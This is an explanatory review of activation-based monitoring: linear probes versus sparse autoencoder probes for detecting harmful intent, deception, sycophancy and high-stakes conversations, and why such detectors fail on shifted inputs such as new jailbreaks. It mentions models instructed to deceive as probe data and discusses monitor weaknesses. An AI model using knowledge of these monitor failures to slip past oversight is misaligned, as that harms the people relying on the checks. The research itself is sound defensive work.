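# Detecting concepts in language model activations: linear probes and sparse autoencoder features under distribution shift

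## How can a concept be read from a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain information about the text that a much simpler program can extract. For example, a classifier applied to the activations can flag a request for help with a cyberattack, or a reply that flatters the user instead of correcting a mistake. The model computes its activations anyway, so the check adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that it takes about six orders of magnitude less computation than running a second language model as a monitor. Google has deployed such detectors on its Gemini models, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes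 For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

There are two main ways to build a classifier that detects a concept in activations. One is to train a linear probe directly on the activations of labelled texts. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without labels, to break activations down into a large set of features, and then to classify with a few of those features. Both methods make sense if models store concepts as directions in their activations (the linear representation hypothesis). There may be more of these directions than the activations have dimensions (superposition).

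### Tokens, layers and labels

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute a change, which it adds to them. The running sum at each token's position is the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Layers pass information to one another through this stream. *Talking Heads* traces how, in two language models, some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. An activation is the residual-stream vector for one token after one layer, so a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model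 yields 3,200 activations.

In these models, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

To specify a concept, a researcher collects texts and labels each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, then runs the model on them and saves the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 labeled datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In one of them, each text is an athlete's name and the label records whether the athlete plays basketball, so "Jimmy Butler" is labeled 1 and "Steve Balboni" is labeled 0. In others, the label records whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room".

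If all the positive examples share some other trait, nothing in the data separates the concept from that trait. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reduce this danger with matched pairs. For deception, they give the model the same true statement twice, once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut off the statement's last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and keep only the activations of the statement's tokens. The words are then identical in both classes, and only the preceding instruction differs. McKenzie and colleagues have GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes queries, then discard those that a word-counting classifier can sort by telltale words such as "trivial".

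### Linear probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. The probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, the bias:

s = w·x + b

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid function σ turns the score s into a probability p. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a probe has weights w = (1, −1) and bias −0.5, the score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary between the two classes.

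Logistic regression finds the weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss. An example with label 1 adds −log p to the loss, and an example with label 0 adds −log(1 − p). The activation above would add 0.47 if the concept is present and 0.97 if it is absent. Training lowers the total loss in small steps. In each step, an example with label y moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x. This moves w towards the activations of positive examples and away from those of negative examples, with a larger move when p is further from the label.

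An activation has thousands of numbers, but the training set often has only about a thousand examples, so many different weightings separate the training data perfectly. Researchers usually choose among them by adding a penalty on the squared size of w (L2 regularisation), which favours small weights. The different weightings may give nearly the same results on texts similar to the training data, but they can give different results on other texts.

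A simpler alternative needs no optimisation. The difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of the positive examples, μ₊, and subtracts the average activation of the negative ones:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

When examples come in matched pairs, subtracting the class means cancels whatever the two members of each pair share. Difference of means ignores how activations vary within each class, whereas logistic regression can give less weight to activation values that vary for unrelated reasons. This often helps, but not always. When Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on data unlike the training set, logistic regression did better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while difference of means did better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief.

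### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually choose a probe's layer by cross-validation. They train a probe at each layer on part of the training data, test it on the rest, repeat with different parts held out, and keep the layer with the best average score. The best layer varies with the concept. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, and suggest that concepts which combine more of the context form in later layers. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in the larger Llama model.

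In the networks that Alain and Bengio studied, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, because the last layer was trained to separate them. A language model's last layers are trained to predict the next token instead, so there is less reason to expect the best layer for reading a concept to be near the end. It still can be. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared three candidate layers in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the last of the three worked best on average over 17 concepts.

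A text has many tokens and the detector must give one answer, so the researcher also has to pick a token or pool the values from several. These are the common rules, with q standing for a second set of learned weights:

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | w·x + b at the final token |
| Mean | average of w·x + b over all tokens |
| Max | highest w·x + b at any token |
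| Attention | weighted average of w·x + b, with each token's weight proportional to e^(q·x) |

The difference between mean and max pooling matters more in long prompts. Suppose that one token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 10 and each of the others scores −1. The mean is −0.99, which hides the high score, while the max is 10. But any harmless token can score high by chance, so a max-pooled detector is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long harmless text than on a short one. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with attention pooling, which raised too many false alarms on long prompts after training on short ones. The probe they selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over the windows, so a short harmful passage can still produce a high score, while a single odd token has less effect.

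The best rule depends largely on where in the text the evidence lies. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. Attention, mean and a score-weighted average did best, and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation can depend on any part of it. Bajwa and Poesio saw the same pattern for high stakes but the reverse for sycophancy. Their sycophantic and candid replies follow one template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over the template diluted the difference. For harmful requests to a chat model, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that probing the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well as taking the maximum over the prompt. They suspect the model gathers the relevant information at that marker.

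The best pooling rule varies across other comparisons. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling was worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 on the 0-to-1 AUROC scale. But the probe's direction was fitted only on last tokens and then applied to every token for max pooling, so the loss mainly shows that a direction fitted at one position can fail at others. Agarwal's comparison is the broadest, with 19 rules on three models. The best rule, which pools over windows of text, averaged an AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.04 to 0.11. Changing how the direction was computed made a larger difference, about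 0.15.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE starts from a large collection of activations and no labels. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a code f, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

f = a(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are biases, and a is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. The code is much longer than the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs whose codes had roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million entries. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its entry in the code.

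Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second, S, penalises codes with too many nonzero entries or entries that are too large, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, because an activation is easier to rebuild with more active features. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code, averaged over many tokens. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used had a dictionary of 131,000 features and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one feature in a thousand was active on a typical token.

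The encoder commonly uses one of three activation functions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and needs a penalty on the sum of the code's entries (L1) to push small values down. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a penalty. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training with JumpReLU penalises the number of active features (L0) directly.

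In the two-number example, suppose the encoder has three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), each with bias −0.5, followed by ReLU. For x = (2, 1), the values before ReLU are 1.5, 0.5 and −3.5, so the code is (1.5, 0.5, 0) and L0 is 2. If the decoder uses the same three vectors as directions and has no bias, the SAE reconstructs 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), which loses 0.5 from each entry of the original (2, 1).

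The missing piece of the activation, (0.5, 0.5), changes a probe's score only if it has a component along the probe's direction. The earlier probe, with weights (1, −1) and bias −0.5, still scores 0.5 on the rebuilt activation because the two missing values cancel. A probe with weights (1, 1) and no bias would drop from 3 to 2. The encoder's negative bias causes the loss, because it keeps weakly triggered features at zero but also shrinks every active one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU to avoid this shrinkage. With JumpReLU, zero bias and a threshold of 0.5, the same encoder gives (2, 1, 0), and the rebuilt activation matches the original.

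Real SAEs lose much more information than a toy example with two dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some features are also useless because they stop activating during training. These dead features made up 7% of that SAE, and the share reached 90% in some of the team's tests without preventive measures.

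### From features to an SAE probe

An SAE alone does not classify whether a particular concept is present, so Kantamneni and colleagues train a probe on its features. They encode the labelled activations with the SAE and compute each feature's average value over the positive examples and over the negative ones. They then rank the features by the absolute difference between the two averages, keep the top k, and fit a logistic regression on only those k values. This is called a k-sparse SAE probe. They use k = 16 for probes a person can inspect and k = 128 for accuracy.

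In the small example, suppose the average code is (1.2, 0.6, 0.1) over positive texts and (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) over negative ones. The absolute differences are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.3, so the probe keeps only the first feature with k = 1, and the first and third with k = 2. The activation (2, 1) has the code (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the one-feature probe receives 1.5. If logistic regression gives a weight of 2 and a bias of −1.5, the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

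This method therefore needs labels both to rank the features and to fit the weights, but not to learn the dictionary. Restricting the probe to a few ready-made features is meant to make it less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training set, but the probe can then use only what the dictionary contains. Gao and colleagues looked for the single feature that best predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks. Smith and colleagues also tried choosing the k features with a logistic regression whose L1 penalty drives most weights to zero, and got results similar to those from ranking by averages.

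Taking the largest value of each SAE feature over all tokens (max pooling) makes sense if each feature stands for something, because the result shows whether that thing occurred anywhere in the text. The individual numbers in a raw activation probably have no such meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that max pooling them works poorly. Comparing the two with max pooling therefore favours the SAE. Their max-pooled SAE probes outperformed an ordinary probe that used only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets tested. When the ordinary probe could also use attention pooling, the share fell to 8.7%.

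### Measuring a detector

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to a perfect ranking. If three positive texts score 3, 2 and 0, and three negative texts score 1, −1 and −2, the positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

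Besides ranking examples, a detector in use needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an example. Recall is the share of positive examples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector above flags two of the three positives and one of the three negatives, so its recall is 67% and its false-positive rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false positive without lowering recall here, but in general a higher threshold lowers both rates.

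AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a probe fails at a fixed threshold. If every score in the example dropped by 2 on a new kind of text, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 would fall to 33%. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for comparing probes, partly because no single threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. But someone who must set a threshold before seeing the new data has reason to look at other measures too. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

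A probe can also rank examples well but miss many positives when few false alarms are allowed. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases on the test data, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If the concept is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each real case found. Among a million conversations of which 100 are high-stakes, such a probe would raise about 10,000 false flags to find 43 real cases. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the conversation to a more expensive check, but it would be hard to defend if a flag blocked the user.

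### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, even when the individual texts are new, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Researchers have tested several kinds of difference, and a detector that works on one may fail on another.

The change that looks mildest is putting the same content in new words or another language. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to find "living room" in English sentences and tested it on French translations. Of the other seven shifted datasets they used, two also change the language, three alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters, and two are harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment.

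A new domain changes what the texts are about or where they come from. Bajwa and Poesio trained sycophancy probes on claims about cities, translations and companies, among others, and tested them on arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues went from synthetic queries to material that included medical records and real conversations. The format often changes too, as when Kramár and colleagues moved from short prompts to very long ones. Smith and colleagues changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also added harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as repeating it in capitals, so that alarming words alone would not determine the label.

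A probe's performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data depends heavily on how far the new domain is from the training domain. Bajwa and Poesio tested the same five deception probes on two OOD sets. In the first, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the background differs. Four of the probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on this set. In the second, the answers differ, and the best probe reached 0.71. A single figure for OOD performance is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the shift.

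New combinations of familiar concepts are a subtler case. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines this case with three concepts. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. If the concepts are politeness, chemistry and harmful intent, a probe could be trained on polite chemistry questions and harmful chemistry questions, then tested on polite requests with harmful intent. All three concepts appear in the training data, but there politeness reliably indicates that a request is harmless.

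In the last kind of shift, the model changes while the texts stay the same. When developers train a model further, its weights change, so the same sentence produces different activations. A probe or SAE that was trained on the old version and not retrained can then fail on texts it classified correctly before the update.

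## Why might learned features generalise better than a trained probe?

How well a detector works on unfamiliar texts depends on which patterns it learned from its training examples. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort these patterns into three kinds. Noise is a pattern that exists only in the training examples, so it fails even on new texts from the same source. A spurious cue predicts the concept in new texts from the same source but not in texts from other sources, while the true signal predicts it in both.

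With enough training data, a classifier stops fitting noise, because a coincidence among 50 examples rarely holds among 5,000. More data from the same source does not remove a spurious cue, because the new examples contain it too. In the DeepMind team's test, both linear probes and SAE probes classified new texts from the training source almost perfectly, so noise could not explain a difference between them on unfamiliar texts. The difference had to come from each method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

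### The case for using a few features

A linear probe can use its thousands of weights to combine many weak patterns, including spurious ones, whereas a k-sparse SAE probe has only k weights. If the SAE's features match concepts that the model uses, the few features that best separate the classes should represent the concepts that matter most.

Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple logical combination of a few basic concepts. Some would be part of the harm itself, such as danger or violence, and others would only accompany it, such as the typical wording of a jailbreak. They expected the SAE to have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each concept. They expected SAE probes to outperform linear probes on unfamiliar texts. They did not expect this on familiar texts, because training fits a linear probe's direction to the labels, while an SAE learns its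 dictionary without them.

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned the same way. They looked for an advantage from learned features in the settings where a good inductive bias should help most: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test texts that differ from the training texts.

### What theory says about sparse classifiers

The argument has some mathematical support. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) start with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could fit these photos by identifying the animal, or by identifying the animal when the pixel is red and giving the opposite answer when it is yellow. These rules differ only on photos with a yellow pixel, which the network never sees in training. A preference for sparse rules selects the first because it uses one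 feature instead of two.

Their theorem covers a correct rule f that uses at most k of n features, and a classifier h that also uses at most k and makes no mistakes on m training examples. Suppose that

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, h has an error rate of at most ε on the training source. The same holds on any other source where the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in training. Everything else about the inputs can change. The number d is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, which is the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier on k features, d is k + 1. The term k log n is the price of searching for the right k features.

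Choosing the features requires few extra examples, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. For 16 features out of 131,000, d + k log n is about 206, while a linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of 4,097. The sparse probe would then need about a twentieth as many examples. With the constants that Aaronson and colleagues prove, however, the advantage shrinks to about a factor of two, and for 128 features it disappears.

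The theorem requires the training and test sources to match on the features that h uses, as well as on those that f uses. A sparse classifier h can still use a cue, and if that cue changes between the sources, the guarantee no longer applies.

A second version of the theorem replaces the k features with a few directions in the input space. This version also applies to a linear probe, which uses a single direction. The probe transfers if the joint distribution of activations along its direction and the correct direction stays the same, even if activations change along other directions. A linear probe can therefore be robust to irrelevant changes without a dictionary, though a good dictionary may reduce the number of examples needed to find the right direction.

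Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on US census data. They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. Weakening the penalty let the classifier use more of the 711 available columns. The accuracies below give equal weight to high and low earners:

| Average number of columns used | New Californians | Texans |
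|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy on Texans peaked at about 100 columns, although the Californian results gave almost no reason to stop there. This supports moderate sparsity over either extreme. But most of the later drop came between 604 and 702 columns, as the penalty weakened a thousandfold. Large weights probably caused much of that drop, and the L2 penalty on an ordinary linear probe also limits them. The columns were also survey answers with clear meanings, which an SAE's features may not have.

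### Where the argument can fail

An SAE's code contains no information that the activation lacks, and it usually loses some. That loss could help a probe generalise if it removed the spurious cue. An SAE probe can also learn some rules that a linear probe on the activation cannot, because the encoder's thresholds make the code nonlinear. For example, if one feature responds to positive values along a direction and another to negative values, their sum measures distance from zero, which a linear probe on the activation cannot compute. One reader of the DeepMind post therefore went too far in concluding that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the rules available to a linear probe.

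Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations reconstructed by an SAE and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Reconstruction lowered performance by about 0.002 on new texts from the training source and by 0.048 on unfamiliar texts. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered much more on unfamiliar texts.

The target may also be more complicated than assumed in the argument. Labels for harmful intent depend on the values of the people who write them, so reproducing them might require many of the model's concepts, even with a perfect dictionary. The same reader imagined a model with its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as defined in the dataset. A sparse probe would use that feature and repeat its mismatches with the labels, whereas a linear probe could adjust its direction to fit them. Smith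 and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but note that fuzzy labels would make it surprising that linear probes succeed on new datasets.

If the dictionary lacks a direction that is part of the true signal, an SAE probe has to approximate it with other features, and an approximation that works on the training texts may fail on others. SAE training may also contribute, since *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that the usual methods encourage shortcuts instead of general features. Adding masking to the training improved results on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still did better.

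Even a complete dictionary of clean features would contain features for spurious cues. In an early version of the DeepMind team's data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. A question mark is a simple, meaningful concept, so preferring a few meaningful features is no reason to reject it.

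### When a cue fits better than the signal

Suppose a dictionary contains one true feature, which agrees with the label on 90% of examples everywhere, and one cue, which agrees on 95% in training but 50% after the shift. A one-feature probe chosen by training accuracy uses the cue, and more training data makes this choice more certain. After the shift, the probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is chance, while the true feature would have stayed at 90%.

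The shift also breaks the theorem's condition. If the two features make their errors independently, they agree on 86% of training examples and on 50% of examples after the shift. Each feature could still be active on half of all texts, so checking how often each one is active would not reveal the problem. Aaronson and colleagues give the same warning about their census experiment, where they compared the columns one at a time.

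Using more features can make the probe less dependent on the cue. For example, a second true feature might also agree with the label 90% of the time and make its errors independently. Logistic regression would then weight each feature in proportion to the log-odds that it is right, which is 2.2 for each true feature and 2.9 for the cue. When the two true features agree, they outweigh the cue, so the cue determines the prediction only on the 18% of examples where they disagree.

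| Features in the probe | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95% | 50% |
| One true feature only | 90% | 90% |
| Cue and two true features | 98.1% | 90% |

A strict limit on the number of features can therefore make a probe depend more on one cue. But a larger probe would do worse if its extra features were mostly cues that failed together. Whether sparsity helps depends on how many independent signals and cues the data contains, which nobody knows in advance. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

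### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a stronger version of this point in an exchange on X about the DeepMind results. Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise substantially better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing. Marks saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is, and Marks found the arguments for it somewhat weak. Kantamneni and colleagues, including senior author Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, had similarly allowed that even a model's "true" features might offer only a mild advantage.

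An experiment with a known dictionary qualifies this claim. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made synthetic activations by mixing known concepts, then used the true dictionary to solve for each input's sparse code separately. A classifier on these codes reached about 0.97 accuracy on new combinations of concepts at every size tested. A linear probe reached 0.83 in the smaller tests, with up to 500 concepts. A perfect dictionary can therefore help a great deal. But in this experiment one concept alone determined the label, so the true feature fitted the training data better than any cue. The result does not extend to concepts that need many features, or to data in which a cue fits better.

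Nanda replied that the probing test was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Other practical uses had failed too, and researchers had found defects such as missing features. Nanda would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but took a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. Detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so the failure counted against SAEs either way.

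Nanda's reply holds as a judgement of usefulness whichever explanation is correct. It is weaker as an account of why the sparse probe lost, because a sparse probe can lose to a linear probe even with a good dictionary if it selects a feature for a cue rather than for the concept.

Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is evidence that an interpretability finding is real. For SAE probes, Marks considers it a fair test to have people select features by meaning, either keeping the relevant ones or removing those they recognise as cues. In the first example above, removing the cue would raise post-shift accuracy from 50% to 90%, but a method that only maximises training accuracy would keep it, because removing it lowers training accuracy from 95% to 90%.

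In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues had already tried removing features. They trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses' on data where every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to detect gender. They then used their method, SHIFT, to remove gender-related SAE features from the model's computation, and the classifier identified profession accurately.

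A simpler method also solves this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting gender-related tokens from the biased data gave 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. Marks agreed that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones, but still thought the approach made sense in principle.

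Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three tasks with shifted texts. They had one language model describe the eight features in each SAE probe and another rank those descriptions by relevance, placing likely cues last. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from familiar to shifted texts, so they concluded that cues were not the main reason their SAE probes failed.

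Marks later described a narrower role for these methods in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Interpretability is unlikely to produce a better classifier when the training data resembles the data the classifier will be used on, but it might help when every available example contains a spurious cue. For instance, if all X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second, a classifier may learn to distinguish the hospitals, and moving patients to get better data could be very difficult. Marks recommends trying to collect better data first where that is possible.

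## Which method did better in direct tests on unfamiliar inputs?

In three studies from 2025, researchers trained linear probes and SAE probes on the same labelled texts, then tested both on texts of a different kind. Linear probes generally did better in two, the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team's test on harmful requests. The third, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), covered the detection of unanswerable questions, and both methods did well on some new datasets and badly on others. In a larger comparison from 2026, the better method depended on the model.

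### Adding SAE probes to the standard methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has good classifiers. They ran the texts of their 113 datasets through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activation of each text's last token at layer 20. They trained five standard classifiers on these activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Their SAE probes used k = 16 or k = 128 and dictionaries of three sizes from Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2.

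For each dataset, they picked the classifier with the highest AUROC on validation examples and then measured its AUROC on separate test examples. They did this once with only the standard classifiers and once with the SAE probes added. The change in test AUROC is what a user would gain from having SAE probes, and it can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The SAE probe would be picked for its higher validation score, and the test score would fall from 0.90 to 0.88.

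With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected no gain because an SAE loses some information and the standard classifiers had plenty of data. The result was similar without the selection step. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed standard probes on 2.2% of datasets.

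If a researcher tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score, some will outperform other methods by chance. Selecting probes on validation data prevents this mistake. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets. When they selected by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better. They later added a note to an earlier post on the project, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", saying that their results had become "substantially more negative". The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 keeps the negative conclusion.

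Some design choices favoured SAE probes and others favoured the standard methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores when deciding which SAEs to keep, which slightly favours the SAEs. But including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will score best in validation by luck and then do worse on the test. The team also chose layer 20 because the standard classifiers did best there on average. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another, and proposed trying every method at several layers. At the wrong layer, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related values, whereas a sparse probe cannot. Someone replied that using a single layer does somewhat favour linear probes, but doubted that changing it would make a big difference.

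Many of the 113 datasets also involve similar tasks. In 21, the task is to detect a two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure", and several others cover neighbouring places or closely related jobs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which appears to use the same benchmark, groups the 113 tasks into 60 families of concepts and averages within each family before comparing methods.

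The comparison also depends on how well the linear probe is trained, because an SAE probe could easily look good next to a badly trained one. Kramár and colleagues later reused the datasets with at least 128 examples. Probes with attention pooling reached a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression, but a linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with their own code reached only 0.814.

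Vague concepts and wrong labels cannot fully explain why SAE probes do worse on familiar data, because the same gap appears in synthetic data whose concepts and labels are known exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated activations from a known set of features and tested how well each method detected when a feature was active. Logistic regression reached a mean F1 score of 0.974, and the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

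### Few examples, rare classes and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most when the labelled data is poor, so they tested three conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of training labels they flipped from 0 to 50%. They used the selection procedure for the first two. Flipped labels make validation scores unreliable, so for the third they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 features from a dictionary of 16,000.

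Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting of the three conditions. The procedure often chose them, on up to 40 datasets at once, but this did not improve results on the test examples. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes. With flipped labels, the SAE probe still did better on many individual datasets but worse on average.

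Some summaries make these results sound more favourable to SAEs than they are. In the DeepMind post, Smith and colleagues say the study found an advantage for sparse probing when many labels are wrong and possibly when data is scarce. Sparse probing did win in some of these cases, but that is of little use to someone who cannot predict which ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated these tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using layer 16 and a TopK SAE with about 128,000 features. SAE probes again gave no overall improvement with plentiful data, scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, although the gains on a few datasets were larger than any on Gemma.

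### Changes of language, names and difficulty

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression generally did better on shifted examples than a single probe built on a 131,000-feature SAE. They trained both with plentiful data on eight of their original datasets and tested them on 300 shifted examples for each dataset. They could not use the selection procedure in this test because validation examples from the original source do not show which method will do best on a different source.

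The SAE they used was probably not the best available. Their earlier tests showed that SAEs with more active features make better probes, and Gemma Scope includes an SAE of the same size with an average of 193 active features. They used one with an average of 114 because the website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its features, which they needed for a later analysis. This choice may have made the SAE probe less accurate.

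The range of shifts is also narrow. All three language changes involve detecting an English phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"). A detector can fail on these because it responds to the English words rather than their meaning. That is a real weakness, but many uses of a detector never require it to find a phrase in translation. In three of the other shifts, the inputs are names of historical figures, and the detector must identify whether the person is male, American or a politician.

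With 300 examples split evenly between two classes, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a small difference on any one dataset could easily be chance. The overall direction is more informative than any single result, but it comes from only eight datasets and one SAE.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested a single concept with more varied data. They probed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where their results were most reliable. They labeled a prompt positive if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

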